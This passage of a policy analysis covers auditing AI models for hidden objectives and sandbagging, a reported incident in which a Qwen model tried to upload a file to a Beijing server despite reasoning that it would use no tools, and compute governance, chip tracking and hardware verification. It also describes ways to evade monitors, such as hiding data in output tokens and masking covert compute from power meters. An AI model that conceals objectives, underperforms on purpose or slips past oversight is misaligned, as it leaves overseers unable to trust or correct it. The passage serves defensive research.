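Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential game of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting faults in the reward models used for RLHF, and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams looking for this objective found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model. Four teams and one model are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the split by access is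 notable.

The UK AI Security Institute, with researchers from Anthropic and the safety research organisation FAR.AI, set examiners the harder problem of finding models that were sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of three or four people five models, two of which were sandbagging. The other three were harmless, though two of them had odd habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning. The examiners did not know how many models were sandbagging, and they could not compare the five with one another because the game was meant to simulate examining a single model.

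In the first phase the examiners spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, while tossing a coin for each would have got two or three right on average. They put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three harmless models, and they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed" was Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers.

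In the second phase, the examiners had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. They now identified Cedar as a sandbagger and cleared one harmless model, but lost confidence in their correct verdict on the other sandbagger. Their final score was two out of five.

Retraining worked better than the score suggests. Training on one correct worked example of a test task was enough to bring out a sandbagger's full ability on that task. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking exercises where the second sandbagger was underperforming, but later analysis suggested that retraining would probably have caught the model. However, retraining sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

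Whether a low score was deceptive matters less to a regulator who mainly wants to know what a model can do. The examiner can retrain the model, test it again and plan for the higher score. Taylor and colleagues caution that their models may have been easier to correct than ones that underperform for other reasons. They give no general detection rate because they had only ten models, including five from a practice game, and one team of examiners.

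For a larger sample, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These ranged from the obvious, such as constant flattery, to the subtle, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent searched each model for its hidden behaviour 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses, any one of which could count as a success.

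The agent succeeded in 35.5% of searches when it used only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, and needed no access to the weights. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged across the tools, it ranged from about 51% on the easiest group of models to 22% on the hardest.

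These percentages probably overstate the agent's ability in one respect, because every model had something to find and the agent knew it. A real examiner with ten suspicions about a model would have to work out which, if any, were true. The benchmark does not measure how often the agent would have raised a false alarm about a model with nothing to find, and the British game suggests such errors can be common. On the other hand, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards, and a stronger investigator might find more.

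### What weights and training data added

The three successful teams in Marks and colleagues' game had both the model's weights and its training data. The result does not show which of the two made the difference, so it does not establish that examiners need the weights. The other experiments suggest that access to a model's internals helps less than one might expect.

In *AuditBench*, tools that read or altered a model's internal activity raised the auditing agent's average success rate from about 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models. On the models trained most thoroughly not to confess, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with ordinary conversation. One tool meant to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

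A tool can also reveal a clue that the investigating agent fails to understand. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model that cheated on programming problems by writing code to pass the particular tests. A tool that read the model's internal activity pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, internal features about AI policy helped the agent discover that a model was biased against AI regulation, which it did in 8 of 16 searches with the tool and 1 of 16 without it.

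Probes had a similar record in the British game. They correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tasks, but they also raised false alarms, and the examiners did not trust them enough to rely on them. The weights were more useful for retraining, which gave the examiners their clearest success.

Training data may be the most valuable thing to ask a developer for, because the known tests of a finished model miss some concealed behaviour. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box audits detected nothing unless the auditors already knew whom the model favoured, and little even then. A check of the training data did flag the problem.

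Banerjee and Aarne call data checks significantly underdeveloped, partly because a large model's training data is far too big for anyone to read. They recommend combining these checks with white-box examination of the model. A hostile developer could also give the examiner an edited copy of the data, a problem that none of these experiments faced because the researchers knew which data had produced each model.

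### Alibaba's Qwen and the server in Beijing

A dispute in October 2026 shows how hard it is to infer a developer's intent from what its model does. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, was security-testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* reports that the model instead examined its host computer, then tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. The model had just written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. The upload failed because the test environment had no internet connection.

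According to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026), Cohere said the attempted upload could be a harmless leftover from the environments in which Alibaba trained the model, or a deliberate mechanism for contacting home. Cohere added that nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model could tell which explanation was right.

Outside researchers mostly favoured the harmless explanation. Developers train agents on many practice tasks, and The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* explains that if Alibaba's tasks routinely stored files on its own servers, the model would have learned to do the same. Critics also objected to a follow-up test in which Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command to complete. Some of the addresses the model filled in belonged to Alibaba, but a model trained on thousands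 of such commands might supply them without any purpose.

Cohere replied that the first attempt happened without this prompting, and it published its raw test logs. UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China* reports that one sceptic who studied the logs accepted that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but found no confirmation of a backdoor or deliberate concealment.

The harmless explanation seems more likely. The message contained only placeholder text, and Cohere, which sells competing models to governments, has a commercial reason to raise doubts about Qwen. But a deliberate mechanism could also begin with a harmless test message, so the logs do not rule one out. Alibaba had not commented when the first reports appeared.

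Anyone can download Qwen's weights, so the people arguing about the model already had more access than most outside auditors get, but they didn't have Alibaba's training environments. If those environments included ordinary practice tasks with the same kind of upload, the harmless explanation would be much stronger. Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang said it was "really hard to assign intention or motivation".

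The behaviour was also rare enough for most testers to miss. Cohere saw it in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. At exactly that rate, a tester who watched 10,000 actions would have about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need to watch about 300,000 to have a 95% chance. Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million actions a week might still produce up to 100 attempts in that time.

### What to do after a clean search

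If the developer may be hostile, a search that finds nothing in the finished model cannot certify it. Suppose the examiner thinks there is an even chance that the developer planted an objective, and the search raises no false alarms. If the search would find a planted objective 58% of the time, as the best tool did in *AuditBench*, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 30%. At a 22% success rate, as on the hardest models, the chance is still about 44%. These success rates come from test models and are only a rough guide to real ones, but they are far too low for a model used in a power grid or an intelligence service.

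The examiner needs evidence about how the developer trained the model. Interviews with the people who chose the data would help, as would the training records that a deeper audit examines. Since a hostile developer can falsify its records, the examiner also needs proof that the records come from the run that produced this model. Some of that proof may eventually come from the chips used to train it.

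If the developer will not or cannot supply such evidence, the buyer can still limit what the model can do. Banerjee and Aarne recommend AI control, which assumes that the model may be compromised. The buyer runs it in an isolated environment, gives it narrow tasks, monitors it in real time and has people review sensitive operations. The buyer operates these limits, so they don't depend on the developer's honesty. For example, Cohere's isolated environment stopped the upload without anyone knowing why Qwen had attempted it.

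The Qwen case also suggests that a model's written reasoning can be an unreliable signal to monitor. Banerjee and Aarne include reading this reasoning among the methods of control, but a monitor that relied on Qwen's reasoning would have predicted that it would use no tools. A rule that blocks unapproved connections works regardless of what the model writes.

Isolating a model protects much less when the harm is in its answer. A biased briefing still reaches the minister who asked for it, and insecure code leaves the isolated machine when a programmer copies it into another system. For this kind of work, Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check each other, which helps as long as the same party has not compromised them all. A buyer might reasonably use a doubtful model to summarise public documents on a computer with no internet connection, but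 should not let it write the software for a power station.

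## Compute governance and undeclared training

Auditors can ask for the records of a training run only if they know the run took place. A developer could let them read every log in one data centre while it trains a second model in another. This is undeclared training, which the developer has not reported to those entitled to know about it. Outsiders have no records of it to check, but it requires chips, and large numbers of chips are hard to hide.

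Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and very few firms can make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made over 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The chips also need a building and a lot of power. A cluster of 100,000 chips, with its servers and cooling, draws very roughly 140 megawatts, which is more than the average demand of 100,000 American homes. The chipmaker, the builder and the power company therefore have records that the developer cannot edit, and compute governance tries to use these records.

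### Reporting thresholds

The simplest rule requires developers to report any training run above a certain size. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications), and the developer must notify the European Commission. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26.

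Training an ordinary language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or word fragment, it trains on. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6×10^25 operations. The developer supplies the weight and token counts, so a dishonest one can report a lower total, such as 9×10^24, or not report the training at all.

The threshold is still useful to a regulator who finds the run in some other way, because failing to report is itself an offence. The regulator can punish it without proving that the model was dangerous.

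### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors used to have the same problem. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq declared. Iraq's accounts of this material matched what the inspectors found on site.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave the inspectors much wider powers. They discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a complex the IAEA had been visiting for years. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from another site.

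Until then the IAEA had mostly checked that declarations were correct. It now also set out to check that they were complete, using satellite images, intelligence from member governments and swabs that pick up microscopic particles of uranium. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that requires a state to declare far more, including its uranium mines and the factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can also visit places the state has not declared as nuclear sites, sometimes at two hours' notice. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force. But joining is voluntary, and Iran has twice applied the protocol and then stopped.

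*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides the checking of AI in much the same way. The first part is confirming that the declared models came from the declared training and have the required properties. The second is confirming that nothing is missing, by accounting for the use of every known data centre and making sure there are no hidden ones. An auditor who has done only the first part is in roughly the same position as the IAEA in 1990, having checked what was declared but not whether the declaration was complete.

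The comparison with nuclear safeguards fails in several places. Uranium leaves traces, but a chip that trained a secret model looks the same afterwards as one that served customers. Very few businesses need highly enriched uranium, while thousands have good reasons to own AI chips, so a large cluster is not suspicious in itself. The IAEA can work with fixed quantities, such as the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 it treats as roughly enough for a bomb, whereas the computing needed to train a dangerous model falls as methods improve. Seizing the chips also does not recover copies of the finished model that someone has already made.

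A domestic regulator has some advantages over the IAEA, though. A company isn't a sovereign state, so a court can order a search of its premises. Chips also come from a handful of factories and carry serial numbers, while many countries can mine uranium.

### Accounting for the chips outsiders know about

Compute accounting means reconciling the work a developer declares with the total its chips could have done. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second, and runs them for 90 days. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. If they achieve 40% of their maximum, a share known as utilisation, the total is

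100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.1×10^26 operations

Suppose the developer's declared training, experiments and customer traffic explain 95% of this. The unexplained 5% is about 1.6×10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold and equal to the output of 5,000 of the chips over the whole period. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 operations, the declared and total figures would have to agree to within about 3.2%.

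This is a demanding standard, because the auditor has to estimate the utilisation. If the chips achieved 42% and the auditor accepted 40%, the difference alone could hide the same run. The auditor also needs to know the number format, since many chips do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A developer that wanted room for a secret run could pad its declaration with invented failed experiments, or understate its software's efficiency.

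A 5% gap in a developer's compute accounts could hide ten times as much training if the developer has ten times as many chips, so the biggest developers need the most precise accounts.

Power meters provide only limited evidence of undeclared training. Five per cent of 140 megawatts is 7 megawatts, which a meter can easily register, but the meter shows only that the chips were busy. If the developer has disguised the secret run as declared work, the reading will match what the auditor expects. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest combining the meters with a second check, in which the auditor repeats samples of the declared work on separate, trusted machines and checks whether all the work adds up to the expected total. They list unsolved problems with this plan, including how to estimate the best utilisation a given cluster could reach and how to spot code or data designed to fool the repeat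 test. Signed records from the chips of what they ran could eventually make disguised runs easier to detect.

Auditing and metering require the developer's cooperation, which a law could compel. Governments can start with cruder figures, such as chip imports and power use. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose both, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The operators would supply these figures, but the government could compare them with customs records and electricity bills.

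### Chips that a developer smuggles or rents

Accounting works only for chips the auditor knows about. Export controls are meant to keep chips away from certain developers without needing their cooperation. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and enforces the rules mainly through sellers and shippers. Some checks work only because the buyer does not know about them. *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (SiliconANGLE, August 2025) relayed a Reuters report that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in servers they thought likely to be diverted.

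Smugglers still get chips into China. According to the researcher Erich Grunewald in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, they usually have a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia import the chips legally, relabel them and send them on. Shipments range from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips. Six months later, C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, was still finding active smuggling routes, including purchases by universities.

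With the figures from the accounting example, 10,000 chips could do about 3.1×10^25 operations in 90 days, about three times the EU threshold. One large smuggled shipment would therefore be enough to exceed it.

A company that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them from a cloud provider. Cloud providers can check who their customers are and already know how many chips each one uses and for how long. These checks depend more on the provider's honesty than on the developer's, although a developer can hide behind a front company. They reveal little about a developer that owns its data centres, and a company such as Google, which sells cloud computing and builds AI models, would be checking itself.

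In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made customer checks part of its export controls. Suppliers of advanced chips to a foreign data centre now need a licence if they know the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Russia, Iran or some twenty other places, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. A data centre's owner also needs permission if it later starts renting to such companies. Owners already doing so have 90 days to get a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers renting to someone else who trains or supplies models for these companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

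The rule's treatment of silence is its most useful part for a regulator facing unwilling companies. If a data centre cannot or will not say enough about its customers, and the supplier does not resolve the doubt, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use, so a data centre that refuses to answer loses its supply of chips.

The limit is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation that The Vanguard USA cites. A restricted company renting just under that number would need a little over a year to reach 10^25 operations, on the same assumptions as before. It could go faster by renting from several providers. The rule adds together data centres that share a workload, but a provider that sees only its own part of the work may not know the rest exists.

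The rule also may not survive a legal challenge. BIS had advised that providing computing power was not subject to export controls, and it had supported a bill to change the law, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that the agency's authority for all parts of the rule is unclear.

None of this shows a regulator what an American developer is training on chips it bought lawfully and installed in the United States. Export controls and the November rule address which country's companies use the chips. A domestic regulator could use the same methods, for instance by requiring chipmakers and cloud providers to report large customers, but it would need a different law.

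### Checking where chips are

Location checks are meant to reveal chips that have moved after a legal sale. Satellite navigation is a poor way to do this. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that people can fake the signals, which often do not reach inside data centres. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a server at a known place, called a landmark. The reply cryptographically proves the chip's identity.

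Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a landmark server within 5 milliseconds can be at most about 500 kilometres away. A chip in southern China is at least 1,800 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur and would take at least 18 milliseconds to answer a server there. Its owner can't shorten that time, only add to it. However, a late reply may just be the result of network congestion, and a chip that doesn't reply may be broken, switched off or in China.

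Delay measurements work only if the operator of the chips lets them respond. If it refuses, inspectors at least know which building to visit. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by researchers at Georgetown University, recommends combining delay measurements with physical inspections. CSET expects this to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the shortcomings of the approach have received too little attention. IAPS's earlier *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million for several years. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial".

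CSET also wants one body to track where every chip should be, even after several changes of owner. It wants an independent organisation to run the servers, because otherwise a chipmaker could be responsible for exposing its own customers.

The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory by directing the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Eastland reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which still had to pass. The wording lets companies choose inventory monitoring, an easier option that CSET considers less robust than delay measurements. In a law-journal note, Shao (2026) criticises the act for ambiguous language and a lack of enforcement mechanisms.

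The chip industry opposed the bill. SIA (2026), the American semiconductor trade association, objected in March to compulsory on-chip mechanisms that it called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In a joint letter, CCIA and other industry associations asked Congress to have government and industry engineers evaluate the technology first. This request has some merit, since CSET also recommends a trial period that lets companies choose their own method. Nvidia had also warned of kill switches, which could disable a chip remotely. But *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign document by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in favour of the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill does not require them.

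Nvidia then weakened the argument that tracking is infeasible. On 30 November, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before a Senate committee, the company announced that non-US cloud firms that specialise in renting out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. The software helps prove which chips a customer has and where they are, and BIS can use the records in audits. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 chips and that staff would keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

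A determined smuggler could probably avoid the software. The customer installs it on its own machines, and Nvidia says cryptographic identity checks work only on its two newest chip generations, which excludes the H100, a chip that vendors in Shenzhen have sold openly. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, the location estimate is about as accurate as guessing from an internet address. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who fail to comply. The requirement should still help against a customer that bought 5,000 chips and can show inspectors only 3,000.

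Nvidia's own statements need checking too, because a regulator that relies on the chipmaker's records is trusting a company that profits from every sale instead of trusting the developer. In 2025 Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but CSET now calls such diversion indisputable. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that senators at the December hearing questioned him about smuggling and about sales to Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore.

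Even a perfect location check would not show who is using the chip. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or a business with ties to China. He also argues that people can reroute location signals through other computers. This objection is weaker against delay measurements, because a detour adds delay and makes the chip look further away. The serious danger is that someone copies the chip's secret key into a machine near the landmark, and that machine could then answer in the chip's place.

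### Training that escapes the count

A developer could also spread its training across many sites. Normally the chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections and favours a single site. Some newer methods let groups of chips work separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results, so slower links between cities may be enough. Ten groups of 500 chips would need less than a megawatt each, and nobody would notice them from a satellite. Distributed training tends to be less efficient, and it involves more landlords and technicians who might reveal it. Sales records would still show that somebody bought 5,000 chips, so a register of chips is a better defence than looking for large buildings. However, the register would also give whoever keeps it much private information and power.

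As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold will miss more capable models. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year (an illustrative rate), a model that takes 4×10^25 operations to train today will take 10^25 in two years and fall below the EU threshold soon after. A developer can also get better answers from an existing model by letting it compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total. Regulators can lower the threshold, but they will then collect reports on a growing number of harmless models.

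Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, is the hardest case. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million extra tokens takes about 4×10^18 operations, or roughly three hours on one of the chips in the accounting example. That is less than one two-millionth of the EU threshold. Undoing a model's safety training can take far less data, only a few dozen harmful examples. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as responsible for a new one only if the changes took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

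No realistic accounting system will detect three hours of work on one chip, so a regulator worried about a small, harmful change to an existing model has to examine the model itself and find out who has a copy of its weights. Compute records are much better at revealing a large model trained from scratch in secret.

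## Hardware that proves what a chip has run

Compute accounting estimates how much work a developer's chips did, but it relies on the developer to say what that work was. A hostile developer can also give edited training records to an examiner searching for a concealed objective. Engineers are trying to solve both problems with hard-to-forge records made by the chips or by separate devices next to them.

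### One verification from start to finish

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 chips for 30 days and tells a regulator that the training data contained no virology research. The developer divides the run into 10,000 segments and saves a checkpoint at the end of each.

The developer first declares the run by giving the regulator hashes of the code, the data and each checkpoint. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. It does not reveal the contents, but changing the file changes the hash. During the run, the chips, or a device attached to them, also record hashes of the chips' inputs and outputs.

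The verifier, who may be the regulator or an auditor, then checks that the record's signatures are genuine, that no period is missing, and that the recorded hashes match the declared files. Finally, the verifier picks some training segments at random, repeats the training from the checkpoint before each one, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the developer used data other than what it declared, the two should differ.

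A developer will not want the verifier to take a copy of its model, so Baker and colleagues suggest repeating the computation on a small cluster that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and secures the machines, and the developer controls what information leaves the cluster, which could be as little as "pass" or "fail".

The verifier does not need to repeat the whole run. If a fraction *f* of the declared segments is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

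1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With *f* at 1% and *n* at 300, the chance of catching a false record is about 95%. The 300 checks would take only 3% of the computing used in the original run. But sampling is much less likely to catch small falsifications. A developer that falsified just one of its 10,000 segments would have a 97% chance of escaping, and that segment could easily hold a few dozen harmful examples.

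The formula also covers only declared work, so no number of checks will find a second model trained in an undeclared data centre.

The calculation also assumes that the verifier recognises a false segment after re-running it. Chips may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, so an honest repeat can give a slightly different result. The verifier has to set a threshold for how much difference to accept, and a looser threshold fails fewer honest developers but gives dishonest ones more room to cheat. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) identifies this choice as the limit on what checking can achieve for AI workflows with variable outputs. If the verifier recognised only half the false segments it re-ran, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of success. The chance would be zero if the developer had a forgery that always passed,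 and Baker and colleagues count such forgeries among the unsolved problems.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance with an international agreement on AI. The first uses security features built into the chips. The second uses network taps, devices that copy data passing between chips, and the third uses sensors that measure physical signals such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

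They think each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so several together would still work if one failed. But a developer only has to defeat the weakest part of the system. If none of the layers can find a hidden data centre, a developer could train a model there undetected, however well the layers check declared training.

The layers that rely on people need the least new technology. Baker and colleagues expected determined cheaters to get around the three technical layers until there had been substantial research and testing.

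### Evidence from the chip

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a computer that runs a program and encrypts its memory, so that the computer's operator cannot see or change what the program is doing. When the TEE starts, the hardware calculates hashes of the firmware and program it has loaded and signs them with a secret key, producing a hardware attestation. A verifier checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with the ones it expected.

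*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of this hardware, explains that users must still trust the company not to have put a backdoor in the chip, to keep its master keys safe and to have written firmware without exploitable flaws. They must also trust whoever houses the machine not to attack it physically, and a hostile developer with its own data centre cannot be trusted with that.

Researchers disclosed two practical physical attacks in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. In both, the attacker puts a small device between a memory module and its slot. The encryption turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text every time, which the attacks exploit to extract secrets. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a cheap, three-minute attack that defeats the latest protections from all three major chipmakers. The attacker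 also has to compromise the operating system, which is easy for a developer that already runs it. With a stolen signing key, the developer could then attest that a program ran when it hadn't.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that these attacks require physical access, so machines in tightly guarded data centres are better protected. This reassures a regulator only if someone other than the developer guards the building.

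According to Baker and colleagues, owners also usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after a chip is made, and replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the hardware. The developer produces a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a particular answer, and anyone can check it. According to Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, existing systems can take hundreds of seconds per query for a model with billions of weights. Their method needs less computation because the developer commits to a record of the whole calculation and then reveals only a few randomly chosen parts. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that low-computation methods of this general kind give statistical assurance, which is weaker than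 a full proof.

#### Attestable Audits

A TEE can help show that the product on sale behaves like the one that passed the test, which the emissions inspectors could not show. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for AI safety tests.

The auditor and the developer first use an attestation to confirm that the TEE is running the agreed software. The developer then loads its encrypted model and the auditor loads its encrypted test, so neither sees the other's secrets. The TEE runs the test and publishes the score with hashes of the model and the test. Customers can later get a signed statement with each answer, confirming that the answer came from the model with that score.

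The prototype ran on Amazon's cloud with Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion weights, which the researchers had compressed to save memory. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary AI chip, making the prototype about 48 times as expensive. It was also about 110 times slower. Schnabl and colleagues give a headline overhead of 21.7 times, but that compares a general-purpose processor with an AI chip and leaves out the extra cost of the TEE. Most of the overhead comes from running the model on a general-purpose processor. The researchers expect a version on suitable AI chips to cost perhaps five times as much as normal, which would be affordable for an occasional audit but expensive for every customer's query.

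Compression also lowered the model's score on general-knowledge questions from 58.9% to 51.4%, so an auditor who tests a compressed copy learns only approximately how the full model behaves. Everyone has to trust the hardware vendor, here Amazon, which would be an awkward choice for auditing Anthropic because it is a large investor in the company. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several vendors' hardware, so that each reader can choose which vendor to trust. But a flaw in any one of the systems could then leak the model.

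### Sealed enclosures with their own processors

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposal to protect an AI chip even from its owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. The design builds on an earlier concept by co-author David Dalrymple. Everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could sign statements about the chip's work. Processors in different enclosures could combine their records to confirm, for example, that training a model took less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount.

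The device could also enforce rules, for instance by stopping a training run that exceeds a set size. The owner could control these rules, or the design could require several governments to approve any change to them. Chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working, which would give whoever approved the updates considerable power over the owner.

The enclosure has to be stronger for enforcement than for verifying past work. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider tamper-evident enclosures good enough for verification, because they show signs of having been opened and inspectors would notice if the owner had broken into many of them. But an owner that no longer cares about getting caught could break the seal and run whatever it likes. To prevent this, the enclosure would have to disable the chip permanently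 when someone tries to get in.

The abstract of a talk at Security BSides Las Vegas (2025) warned that an adversary who can study and manipulate the hardware for long enough may extract its secrets. A developer that keeps its chips for years has that time, so inspectors would need to visit unannounced.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large data centres by 2027. Building the guarantee processor into new AI chips would give the best security, but they estimated that these chips would displace older ones in frontier development only 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers began the work. Even if manufacturers had started immediately, in April 2025, they would have missed the target by more than a year. Adding devices to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker might find them easier to disconnect.

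Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that rival countries can inspect it for backdoors. The parties would also have to monitor the factories, because a sound design does not guarantee that the manufacturer followed it.

### Recording what leaves the data centre

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a design for two sides that cannot agree on any processor to trust. A gateway on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. The developer would keep the original data, and the verifier could later demand any part of it for checking at a secure facility.

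The developer worries that the gateway might leak trade secrets, and the verifier worries that the developer might tamper with it. The design uses optical splitters, simple components that divide a beam of light, to give the developer a copy of everything the verifier receives. The developer can therefore confirm that only the expected hashes leave, but cannot alter them unnoticed. Each side also supplies some of the random numbers that the gateway needs, so neither side can use those numbers to hide a message.

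The gateway does not stop a developer from training a secret model inside the cluster. It is meant to make it impractical to get the finished model out through the cables. The biggest remaining gap is the text that the AI sends to customers. Because repeated runs can differ slightly, the developer could choose between acceptable answers in a way that spells out hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token. A fully used cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak

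200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

That is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the chips give exactly repeatable answers could nearly close the gap, and some production systems can already do this under fixed conditions.

The proposal also assumes that somebody guards the building. An employee who walks out with a hard drive never passes through the gateway.

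### Measuring power and current

External sensors have a practical advantage because the verifier can own them and does not need the chip manufacturer's cooperation. Two studies from late 2026 give very different impressions of how well these sensors work, mainly because the studies address different questions.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, ask how much hidden work a power meter could miss. The energy an operation uses depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the developer controls. Suppose 100 units of declared work could use between 100 and 130 joules without any hidden work. The developer does the declared work with 100 joules and uses the other 30 for hidden operations that take half a joule each. This gives it 60 units of hidden work while the meter reading stays within the range expected for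 the declared work alone.

In the worst case, calculated from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format. This is a cautious upper limit that a real cheat might not reach, but a schedule designed to fool the meter could hide at least 0.41 times the chip's capacity for declared work. With several restrictions, including re-running the declared work, the upper limit falls to 0.059.

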